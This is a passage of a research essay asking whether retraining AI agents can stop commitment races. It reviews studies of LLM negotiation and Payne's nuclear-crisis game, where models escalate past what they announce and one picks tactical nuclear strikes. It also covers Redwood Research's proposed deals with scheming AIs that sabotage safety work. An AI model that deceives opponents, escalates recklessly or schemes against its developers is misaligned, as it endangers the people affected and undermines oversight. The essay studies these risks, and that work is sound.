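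Replacing a model can also make things worse. When Bansal and colleagues gave the buying agents 100 search results to start from instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 44% with the newer GPT-5. They ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, so the test may have understated its ability.

Buying agents running on every model usually accepted the first proposal they received. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. GPT-4.1 came closest to comparing offers, but even in its best case it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, chose the first proposal every time under some conditions.

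This bias turns up in models from several companies, including open-weight ones, so each new model probably acquires it during training rather than inheriting it from a particular predecessor. Bansal and colleagues suspect a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions that unfold over time. In either case, replacing the model doesn't remove a fault that returns with each release. The bias also rewards haste by businesses, because responding first gave them a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later responders. A business would therefore gain more from a faster agent than from a better offer, which is a mild commercial version of the commitment race.

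A company's models may also share a style. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models played against each other and against ten standard strategies, such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The tournaments produced almost 32,000 decisions.

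Payne and Alloui-Cros compared an older pair of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a newer pair, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's models were consistently more cooperative, which hurt them badly in hostile conditions. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these styles persistent "strategic fingerprints". If they are right, replacing a model with the same company's next one may leave much of the old disposition in place, perhaps because the company keeps using similar data and training methods. But the evidence is limited, because the study covers only two versions per company and ran each combination of model pair and match length only once.

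### Behaviour that appears only under pressure

Researchers have to simulate a severe dispute to see how models behave in one. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games in pairs as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played one game against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose what they actually did without seeing the other side's choice. The options ran from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option from −95 to 1,000 for how far it escalated the conflict, but showed the models only the descriptions.

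Twelve games had a deadline and nine were open-ended. GPT-5.2 looked almost passive in the open-ended games, where its highest action was typically nuclear posturing (175 on Payne's scale), and it lost all four against other models. With a deadline, its typical peak rose to 900, beyond the threat of a strategic nuclear strike, and it won six games out of eight. It never chose all-out nuclear war, but a rule that simulates accidents twice raised its choices to that level. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent.

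A developer could easily have missed this change. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in an open-ended dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Opponents that had watched it for a whole game also misjudged it. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had tended not to follow through on its announcements, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes.

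Claude Sonnet 4's record in minor disputes was misleading too, because it made the model look like a fairly reliable negotiator. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle range, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases, and at the highest levels it did so in 60%.

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The design of the game probably explains part of this. The more aggressive side gained territory, territory decided the winner, and the instructions described one leader as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk. A model might also treat an obviously fictional crisis as a game to win. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effects of the scenarios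 that contained one.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which human raters reward answers they find helpful and harmless. He thinks this training sets a high threshold for aggression without ruling it out, although he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. If he is right, that is a problem for the objection, because a developer that trained a model against making threats might end up with one that makes them only under extreme pressure. The fault would be less frequent but harder to find.

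Payne tested one model per company, so his results cannot show what happens to a disposition when a company replaces its model, which he lists as a question for future work. He sees striking parallels between these models and the older ones in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, but Claude doesn't fit that pattern well. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving player in the tournaments, whereas Payne calls Claude Sonnet 4 a "calculating hawk". The two models differ in size and the games differ in almost every respect, so the contrast may have little to do with the change of version.

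OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5.2, including GPT-6 Astra. Outside researchers may often finish studying how a model bargains at about the time its successor is released. Someone then has to repeat the experiment to find out whether the findings apply to the new model.

### Tests for irreversible commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look for a more specific fault, in which a model makes or recommends a commitment that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later. In the research agenda, DiGiovanni describes tests of both behaviour and reasoning. A model would fail if it endorsed such a commitment, even at a user's request, or if it overlooked a safe Pareto improvement that was clearly advisable. It would also fail if it rushed into a high-stakes decision without looking for relevant information it had the time and tools to find, which is the failure closest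 to the danger in a commitment race.

The researchers would start with ordinary conversations, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then use more elaborate settings, such as Payne's nuclear simulation and Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can gain from disarming. The agenda, published in April 2026, linked to a preliminary example but gave no failure rates. DiGiovanni reports only an informal impression that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material.

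He also doubts how much the tests will reveal. Clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is uncertain how well evidence from current systems will apply to future ones. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent tests all miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, 100 tests have a 37% chance of finding nothing, and a developer needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With a rate of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Automated testing makes this many tests practical, but they help only if the prompts include the conditions that trigger the behaviour. If a model becomes aggressive only when it faces a deadline, a developer could run any number of tests that set no deadline and find nothing.

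Transfer to future systems matters less for the objection than for the Center's plans, because a developer that relies on retraining can test each new model. It would need to keep doing so, with tests that stay relevant as models become more capable.

The Center has deliberately limited its tests to unambiguous mistakes. DiGiovanni worries that broader attempts to change how models bargain could have large and harmful side effects. A developer could therefore use the tests to find certain clear errors, but not to learn whether its agent demands too much.

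A developer may also mistake a fault for a safeguard. DiGiovanni imagines developers who strictly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. One possible safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that opponents threaten that goal instead of what the agent's principal cares about. The rule would prevent the AI from adopting one if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a person. An AI that followed the strict rule would pass an ordinary safety test, so the developer would have no reason to look for a better rule.

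### Who might want a hard bargainer?

The Center would count it as a failure if a model made a reckless commitment because its user asked for one, but the user, who is the one paying, might call that good service. In Anthropic's staff market, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used, and a more capable agent got them better prices.

Telling an agent to be aggressive had much less effect. One participant asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the instructions had no statistically significant effect on sale prices, and they did not make a sale more likely. If this held everywhere, customers would have reason to pay for a skilled negotiator but not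 for a threatening one, and a developer could remove the threats at little commercial cost.

Aggression was more successful in Payne's simulation. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models by escalating further than they would. GPT-5.2's opponents escalated against it because they expected it to hold back. Opponents backed off after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, but the more aggressive player could still win by taking territory. Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI as an aid in crises. An official who judged models by their results in a game like this would have little reason to choose the restrained one.

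Competition may push companies the same way. MacAskill and Davidson expect that it could lead to models that never refuse a request in military settings. They imagine a company whose model has an exemplary character and sabotages a military operation that it reasonably believes to be unjust. The president denounces the company, and the armed forces switch to a competitor's model that follows instructions. In another version, the model follows clear rules on military use, written with input from both main political parties, and helps with the operation. A government or a company may also want an agent whose position nobody can soften later, to make its threats more credible (*Can an AI that may be retrained make a promise or threat that others believe?*).

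A simple model shows how demand for hard bargainers could persist even though they harm their users as a group. Suppose each deal is worth £100 in total. Two soft agents split it equally. A hard agent gets £70 from a soft one, which keeps £30. When two hard agents meet, half of their deals collapse, so each gets £25 on average. If everyone uses a soft agent, a customer gains £20 per deal by switching to a hard one. If everyone uses a hard agent, a customer gains £5 per deal by switching back. Customers have no reason to switch in either direction when 80% of agents are hard. Everyone then averages £34 per deal, compared with £50 if all agents were soft. These numbers are invented, but any payoffs with the same ordering lead to a mixture of hard and soft agents.

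### Reasons to prefer a gentler one

A developer that supplies agents to both sides of a market loses something when deals collapse, because the disappointed customers are all its own. It also gains little when one customer's agent gets the better of another's. In the staff market, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus, so the Opus seller gained at the expense of another Claude user. The developer's incentive to remove a bad bargaining disposition disappears if the agent on the other side belongs to a competitor.

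Repeat business is another reason for restraint. In the tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, each player earned 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5 points, and the cooperator earned nothing. Suppose the opponent cooperates until someone defects and then defects for the rest of the match. If the chance of another round is δ, a player who always cooperates can expect 3 ÷ (1 − δ) points in total, and one who always defects can expect 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is ½ or more. Some matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, so cooperation would earn an average of 30 points and defection 14. Others had a 75% chance of ending, so cooperation would earn 4 and defection about 5.3.

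A supplier and a retailer who expect to trade for years are in a situation like the longer match, so their agents have good reason to behave well. A dispute that could destroy one of the parties is closer to the short match, because there may be no later round in which to retaliate. The prospect of repeat business therefore restrains agents most in everyday bargaining, which developers can already observe.

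Reputation has a similar weakness, because other people have to notice conduct before it can damage a developer's reputation. A developer may lose customers if its agents make open threats or often leave with no deal. But the participants in the staff market could not tell a worse negotiator from a better one.

Legal liability could be a stronger incentive if courts held developers responsible for what their agents do in negotiations. Anthropic says the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". A developer therefore has little idea what a reckless ultimatum by its agent might cost it. Liability also works best for losses a company can pay for, such as those from a broken supply contract, and gives a weaker incentive to prevent a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate the victims.

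States have their own reason to prefer predictable systems. MacAskill and Davidson describe a country that is six months ahead of its rival in AI. The rival doesn't know whether the leading country's systems would help depose the rival's government, so it threatens to attack data centres. If both countries' systems followed a jointly negotiated constitution that each side could verify, the rival would have no reason to make that threat. A government that understood this might ask developers for restraint, though it would need its rival's agreement and a way to check compliance.

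Developers' incentives may also change with public expectations, which MacAskill and Davidson think are still unsettled. People might come to expect AI systems to have ethical commitments of their own and be horrified when one helps with something unethical. Or they might see an AI as an extension of its user's will, and companies would then build for that expectation. The first widely used agents will influence which view takes hold. If those agents bargain ruthlessly and their owners get used to it, customers may think a developer that later softens its agents has made the product worse.

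## Can an AI that may be retrained make a promise or threat that others believe?

An AI agent that bargains hard is less useful to its owner if the other side knows that someone can overrule it, because the other side can refuse the agent's demand and wait for the developer to step in. The agent's promises also become less believable, because a developer that can train it to stop making threats can also train it to stop keeping its word. The objection assumes that developers keep this power, so it matters how much the power weakens their position in a negotiation and whether they would be tempted to give it up.

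### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer often gains by losing the freedom to concede. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he says $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he is buying for a company whose directors have authorised him to spend at most $16,000, and whose rules prevent the directors from meeting again for several months. If the seller knows this and has made no binding commitment of his own, he does best to accept $16,000.

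The buyer's position is strong only because the directors can't meet. If they could meet that evening, the seller would hold out for more. A developer that can edit a system prompt overnight is like a board that can meet that evening, so an opponent learns little from the prompt's firm wording.

Threats are especially easy to undermine. Schelling has in mind threats to do something that would also hurt the threatener, such as holding a costly strike over a few cents an hour. If such a threat fails, both sides would prefer not to see it carried out, and the other side can foresee this. Any visible way out therefore makes the threat less believable from the start, and the developer's power to retrain the AI is a very visible one.

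A promise needs something that will hold the promiser to it. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because few people would lend money to a company that no court could hold to its debts. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go but doesn't dare, because the prisoner has no convincing way to promise silence. Both would be better off if the prisoner could make that promise.

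Being unable to concede can also protect people from threats. Some lorries carry signs explaining that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the driver. An agent that never pays blackmailers protects its owner in the same way, but only if the owner can't order it to pay. If the owner can, the blackmailer will threaten the owner instead.

### A game with a revisable agent

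Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units of computing capacity. A's agent demands 60. B can accept the remaining 40 or demand 60 as well. If neither side gives way, the talks collapse and each gets 10. There is a probability q that A's developer revises the agent in time, so that it accepts 40 and B gets 60. By standing firm, B can expect:

60q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 50q

This is more than 40 when q is greater than 0.6.

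Once B has stood firm, the developer will want to step in, because A gets 40 if the developer revises the agent and 10 if it doesn't. The developer could announce in advance that it will never interfere, but B can compare the same payoffs and would have little reason to believe it. So q depends mainly on whether the developer can act in time.

If A's developer gives up the power to revise, and B can see this, q is zero. B then has to choose between 40 and 10, so it accepts 40 and A gets 60. But if both developers give up the power and neither sees the other do it, neither agent backs down and each side gets 10.

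The developer's power to intervene is worst for A when it works only some of the time. If B stands firm and the developer intervenes with probability q, A's expected payoff is 40q + 10(1 − q). When q is 0.7, that is 31, and the talks collapse 30% of the time. A would get 40 if the developer were certain to intervene, and 60 if intervention were impossible.

The speed of the dispute therefore matters a great deal. In a negotiation that lasts a month, a developer has time to notice the deadlock and change the agent's instructions, so q may be close to 1. If two programs settle a dispute within seconds, q may be close to zero unless a person has to approve the final step. Even if a developer has every power that the objection assumes, its agent could still make believable threats in fast negotiations.

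The cost of revising the agent also affects how believable its threat is. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models commitment as arising from the cost of conceding, so commitment depends on what the parties demand. If revising the agent costs A's developer k units, the developer will do so only when 40 − k is more than 10, so k must be less than 30. If the stakes were a thousand times larger, the developer would pay up to 30,000 to avoid a collapse, but a round of fine-tuning would cost about as much as before. A developer probably won't retrain a model over one customer's disputed invoice, so an agent's firmness about the invoice is fairly credible. But the developer would pay almost any retraining bill to avoid a disaster. So if there is enough time, the power to retrain undermines threats most in the largest disputes, which are the ones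 that worry people about AI conflict.

### Delegates with hidden or changeable instructions

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies, where owners compete through managers. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) examines how owners would choose to pay those managers. When firms compete over how much to produce, an owner does best to reward a manager for extra output by more than that output adds to profit. This makes the manager more aggressive than the owner would be. When firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, the owner rewards the manager by less than the extra output adds to profit, which discourages the manager from chasing sales with low prices. So under some kinds of competition, an owner may want a delegate who is less aggressive than the owner.

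These results assume that rivals can see the managers' contracts and that owners can't renegotiate them. Neither assumption fits an AI agent well, because its instructions are usually private and its developer can change them.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that contracts hidden from outsiders can't serve as commitments under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between owner and agent, such as getting the agent to work hard, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. The result concerns Nash equilibria, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy. An owner's secret instructions can't influence a rival who never sees them. If a company merely claims that its agent has private orders never to go below 60, the claim should have little effect on a rival.

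Katz also found that when his conditions fail, as they typically do in practice, a term that the owner included for other reasons, such as sharing risk, can commit the agent as a side effect. Something similar could happen with AI. Developers train agents to persist so that they finish difficult tasks. Because developers have this ordinary reason for making agents persistent, an opponent may believe that such an agent will hold out in a negotiation.

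Later studies found that hidden commitments can work in more cases. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, analysed an ultimatum game with two possible offers. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer reverses the amounts. A responder who plays for herself will accept $1, so the proposer makes the low offer.

Now suppose she can hire an agent to answer for her. She can pay the agent for accepting any offer, or she can choose a tough contract that pays only for refusing low offers and accepting high ones. The proposer sees that she has hired an agent, but not which contract she chose. If he thinks the contract is tough with probability t, a low offer earns him $5(1 − t) on average and a high offer earns him $1, so he should make the high offer if t is at least 0.8. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he has good reason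 to believe the contract is tough, since she wouldn't pay an agent to do what she would have done herself. Hiring is worthwhile if it costs her less than $4 in total.

They admit that the game also has equilibria in which she doesn't hire anyone, although they find these less plausible. They also assume that she can't renegotiate the agent's contract once play has started. This assumption fails for an AI developer, which can revise its agent.

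*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains how renegotiation can make a contract useless as a threat. A contract works as a threat only if it makes the delegate act against the owner's interests in some situation that the owner hopes to avoid. If that situation arises, the owner and the delegate both gain by renegotiating. If they can do so easily, everyone else expects it and ignores the contract, even if it is public.

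A contract can still make a commitment believable if it is difficult to renegotiate. In one of their examples, a responder gets 3 from accepting a high offer, 1 from accepting a low offer and nothing from refusing either. She signs a contract that requires her to pay a third party a fee if she accepts an offer, and 1 less than that if she refuses. Refusing a low offer is now as good for her as accepting it, so she can carry out a threat to refuse. After a low offer, she and the third party could both gain by scrapping the contract. But if the third party can't see the offer, it can't rule out that the offer was high and she wants to pay a smaller fee. It therefore insists on the original contract, and her threat remains believable.

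The table summarises the main results for a side that acts through a delegate, or signs a contract with a third party, before the game begins.

| Can the other side see the contract? | Can the parties to it change it during the game? | Does it work as a commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | It can in games where players move in turn, but other outcomes are possible |
| Yes or no | Yes, without difficulty | No |
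| No | Yes, but one of them can't see the opponent's move | In some games |

According to Gerratana and Koçkesen, the last row covers ultimatum offers like the one above. But they found that the contract made no difference in a simple coordination game.

The first premise of the objection requires a developer to notice what its agents are doing. A developer that reads the full record of a negotiation can see when its agent is holding out against a reasonable offer, and can easily decide to revise the agent. Without the record, perhaps because the negotiation is confidential, the developer can't tell whether a request for softer instructions is justified. Better monitoring therefore makes an agent's threats less believable, so a company that valued those threats would have a reason to withhold the record from the developer.

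### How revisability affects commitment races

If each side knows that the other's developer can and will revise its agent, neither gains much by training a stubborn one, because the opponent will wait for the revision. This removes much of the reason for a commitment race, which supports the objection. The expectation of retraining is enough to have this effect, even if no retraining happens.

But the same expectation benefits whichever side gives up the power to revise. Suppose that A and B usually settle on 50 each if both can back down. If A visibly binds itself to demand 60, B accepts 40 and A gets 10 more than usual. But B may also have bound itself without A's knowledge, in which case A gets 10 if it is bound and 40 if it is flexible. If the probability of this is r, A can expect 60 − 50r by binding itself and 50 − 10r by staying flexible, so binding is better for A when r is less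 than a quarter.

Schelling noted that the risk of both sides committing at once discourages each from committing. In this example it doesn't stop them entirely. If each side binds itself a quarter of the time, neither gains by doing so more or less often, and both bind themselves and clash in one dispute out of 16. Binding is most tempting when almost everyone else stays open to revision, because the risk of a clash is then small.

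In the game above, B demands 60 instead of accepting 40 because A's developer may step in. This supports DiGiovanni's warning that revocable demands invite higher ones. A may also become less careful, since a developer that expects to fix a deadlock later could let its agent open with a demand for 70.

DiGiovanni discusses a similar problem with safe Pareto improvements. Agents that expect such an arrangement to limit the damage from conflict may demand more, so others may agree to it only if taking part doesn't raise anyone's demands. A developer that can still retrain its AI doesn't give its opponents that assurance.

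Binding commitments don't always lead to conflict. In Dutta's model, bargainers who are familiar with each other reach agreement immediately. Replacing an AI system may make this harder, though, because an opponent that had learned how one version bargains would have to learn how the next one does.

### Promises and deals with misaligned AIs

Two parties can both lose if they can't make believable promises. Suppose A's agent promises to supply computing capacity next month that is worth 30 to B and costs A 5, and asks B to pay 15 today. B should agree only if it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that A's developer will change the agent so that it doesn't deliver. If B refuses, together they miss out on a gain of 25.

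In ordinary business, the company that runs the agent can sign a contract. B can then sue the company for breach even if the model has since been retrained or replaced. The problem is more serious where no court can enforce a promise, for instance between rival states, or where the loss would be too great for anyone to repay.

Dividing the exchange into small steps is a partial solution. Schelling gives the example of two people who each agree to donate a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If they pay in small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. A and B could similarly exchange capacity and payment day by day, so that a sudden change of model would cost B one day's payment. This works for divisible goods, but not for a promise to refrain from a single decisive attack.

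The problem is particularly difficult between a developer and its own AI, because the developer has power over the AI. Redwood Research studies how to reduce the risk from misaligned AIs, which have goals that conflict with their developers' intentions. Its *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that developers offer some of these AIs a deal. The AI would admit that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security weaknesses it has found. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation that acts for the AI.

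An AI might accept a deal partly because it expects to be replaced. A model that is too weak to seize power can expect more capable successors, and it can't count on them to share its goals. Redwood Research suggests that developers could make shared goals less likely by deliberately changing major parts of the training process, such as the data, between models. The prospect of replacement therefore strengthens the developer's bargaining position.

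But the AI has to believe that the developer will pay. Redwood Research regards this as the main obstacle. If an AI admits to being misaligned, the developer could use that information to retrain it. Also, by default, only the developer would remember the negotiation. The article recommends that companies promise to compensate a model for revealing that it is misaligned, but the AI would have to believe that promise too.

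A developer could make up for an AI's doubt that it will be paid by offering more. If an AI would cooperate in return for a certain payment of $10 million, but thinks the developer has only a one in five chance of paying, it would need an offer of $50 million. But an implausibly generous offer may itself make the AI suspicious. Redwood Research also suggests paying immediately when the AI can show at once that its behaviour has improved, which would help developers build a record of keeping their word.

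Retraining can help make an AI's own promise credible. If the AI accepts a deal, the developer would train it on documents about the deal so that it keeps to the terms in other conversations. The developer has no reason to undo this training later because it benefits from the promise. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also lists fine-tuning as a way an AI might commit itself, along with tools that let others check by inspecting the inside of the model. Even so, Redwood Research acknowledges that an AI will struggle to promise things that nobody can verify, such as never attempting to take over. Retraining is more of a problem when a developer makes a promise to an AI, or its agent makes one to an outsider, and the developer would later gain by breaking it.

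### Reputation

A developer could try to show that it doesn't overrule its agents by holding firm in one dispute after another. In the game, refusing to revise the agent costs A 30, because A gets 10 instead of 40. If this convinces later opponents to give way, A gets 60 in each later dispute instead of 40. If δ is the chance of another such dispute each time, the developer should hold firm when:

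20δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 30

This means δ must be at least 0.6. In other words, the developer must expect at least 1.5 more disputes on average. A company whose agents negotiate thousands of supply contracts would easily meet this condition. Schelling makes a similar point about insurance companies, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist because they have a reputation to protect for later accidents.

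Like the incentive from repeat business, this method works less well in a dispute that could destroy one of the parties, because there may be no later dispute. It also requires other people to know both the original demand and the final outcome. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies repeated disputes in which one side claims resources and the other sees the claim only imperfectly. The responder can deter aggressive claims if both sides see the same evidence, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it. Two agents that negotiate in private and keep separate, incomplete records might therefore learn little from each other's punishments.

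Developers also need a reputation for intervening, because they want regulators and customers to know that they can stop a misbehaving agent. OpenAI, for example, has publicly described rolling back one model and shelving another. A developer could say that it intervenes for safety but not to rescue a bad bargaining position. However, a standoff that threatens a catastrophe is a safety problem, so an opponent would expect the developer to intervene.

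### Visible instructions

A developer could instead publish its agent's instructions or let the other side read its code, which removes the secrecy that Katz analysed. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes how a player can commit itself by sending a delegate with irreversible instructions, but publishing instructions doesn't make them irreversible. The other side learns what the agent would do now, and the developer could change that an hour later. Public instructions that the developer can freely change therefore fall in the third row of the table above. A developer that announced its instructions and then secretly changed them might still influence the other side, though Gerratana and Koçkesen cite earlier research which found that this depends on the type of game.

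Two AIs may fail to agree even if nobody can change their instructions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both owners get nothing.

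Each owner submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing a slot. An owner might expect the other's program to insist on its favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists on its own. The best response is to submit a program that always insists. If both owners do this, they get nothing. The programs can read each other's code, but each owner had to choose a program before knowing what the other would submit.

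DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate. Each keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash and both programs accept the same alternative, they switch to it. The assistants would then choose the third slot. Under certain assumptions about the owners' beliefs, each owner would always want a program willing to fall back at least as far as the lowest payoff that owner could get from any efficient agreement.

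Suppose that the only efficient agreements in the game between A and B are 60–40 and 40–60. The fallback would then give each side 40 and waste the remaining 20. Both sides lose much less than they would in a collapse, and B gains nothing by standing firm, because it would also get 40 by conceding. If A's developer instead retrains its agent during the dispute, B gets 60 for standing firm. So a fallback agreed in advance can limit the damage without rewarding the more stubborn side, which last-minute retraining can't do. But a developer would have to design the fallback before the dispute, and the other side would have to trust that nobody would remove it. DiGiovanni adds that the results so far assume the agents can verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. Researchers still need to find out whether simpler methods would work.

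### Third-party guarantees

Suppose A's developer deposits 35 units with a bank and forfeits them if its agent accepts less than 60. If A settles for 40, it is left with 5 after the forfeit, which is less than the 10 it gets if the talks collapse. B should therefore accept 40. But the bank collects the deposit only if A settles for less than 60, so once B holds out for 60, the bank can expect to get nothing and would do better to release A for a payment of 5. A would then accept 40 and keep 35, leaving B with 60. B can work this out in advance, so the deposit may not persuade it to accept 40.

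Schelling recognised this problem with contractual commitments, which often just add another party to the negotiation. He suggested making bets with so many people that negotiating with them all would be impractical, or using an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. A program that nobody can alter would be a stronger safeguard against renegotiation (*What if the commitment is held outside the model?*).

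A third party can guarantee a promise more easily than a threat, because the side that received the promise still wants it kept when it comes due and will resist any attempt to release the third party from its guarantee. When the time comes to carry out a threat, both sides would gain by cancelling it. Developers could therefore keep the power to retrain their agents and use courts or deposits to make many of the agents' promises believable, without also making their threats more believable.

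For deals with misaligned AIs, Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees have a duty to represent the AI's interests. An AI isn't a legal person and can't enforce a contract itself, so the trustees would hold the money for it. Most of the payment would probably stay in escrow until people could better check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would mainly have to trust the foundation instead of the company.

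The article says the trustees might be hard to bind legally, because the law wasn't designed for this purpose, and recommends choosing people who care about the task. The AI would also need to believe that the foundation exists. It would learn about the foundation from its training data and its developer, and it may know that researchers sometimes train models to believe invented facts.

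## Which copies and agents can the developer no longer change?

The developers in the previous section could revise their agents whenever they had the time and a reason. Premise 4 of the objection requires that a developer be able to revise every running copy of a model. A developer can revise the copies on its own servers, but not downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and it has only partial control over agents that customers build around a hosted model.

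### What publishing the weights hands over

A developer that releases an open-weight model puts the model's weights on a platform such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them and pass on copies. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year or less.

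A developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up monitoring, filters and bans on particular users, because these all depend on controlling access to the model (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). It also can't withdraw the model or improve its safeguards when somebody finds a weakness. Training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests stays in the weights, but people who hold the weights can often easily reverse it.

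Unlike many programs on a phone or laptop, a downloaded file of weights doesn't check for updates or replace itself. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek improved its R1 model in May 2025, it released the new version as a separate set of weights. DeepSeek could move users of its own service to that version, but anyone who had downloaded the January files still had the January model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". They think a licence adds little control because it is hard to enforce, and mention the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

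For some users this permanence is an advantage. AISI lists as a benefit of open weights that they offer a dependable base that providers "can't change or deprecate". A company whose hosted agent became more accommodating after an update might move to an open-weight model to avoid the next one. That would also change its bargaining position. In the earlier game over computing capacity, B stood firm when it thought the chance of a timely revision was above 60%. If A's agent runs on an open-weight copy, only A can revise it, so B can't count on a worried developer to step in.

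### Fine-tuned descendants

People who download a model often change it and publish the result. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) classes a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, merged or quantised. Merging combines the weights of several models, and quantisation rounds the weights so the model runs on cheaper hardware. People also train adapters, small files of extra weights that modify a base model when the two run together.

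In July 2025 Hugging Face had about 1.86 million model entries, with 3.02 million recorded links from parent to child models, according to *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026). The number of entries grew 37% in about seven months, to 2,556,240 by 3 February 2026 (*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, 2026). Most of these models could not negotiate, since Özcan and colleagues put the number of text-generation models on the platform at just over 200,000 in mid-2025, and many of those are small.

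*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives of granite-3.1, a language model from IBM. If IBM discovered that granite-3.1 made reckless threats and published a corrected version, none of the 146 would change. Their makers would have to repeat their work on the new weights, and some would have lost interest by then. IBM also couldn't be sure of reaching every maker, because researchers reconstruct these family trees from tags and other metadata, which are often incomplete, and a derivative that was never uploaded leaves no trace on the platform.

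Descendants can also behave differently from the original. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. A model that bargains reasonably at release could therefore have descendants that don't, even if nobody intended it. Descendants could also bargain more reasonably than the original, since any of those 146 developers might notice the threats and train them out.

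### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a power that seems to address this problem. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. It may also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can impose penalties from August 2026, according to inno3's *Open source and AI*.

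Giving a model away doesn't put it outside these rules. The definition of "making available on the market" reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes free supply on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some transparency duties, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 104*, this exemption doesn't cover models that may present a systemic risk.

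Suppose the Commission asks a provider to recall an open-weight model because its copies make reckless threats. The provider can take down the files, stop offering the model through its own services, publish a warning and write to the business customers it knows about. These steps would slow the model's spread because fewer new users would find it, but the provider can't delete copies from other people's machines. Car recalls work partly because owners want the fault repaired and can't keep a copy of the car they send back.

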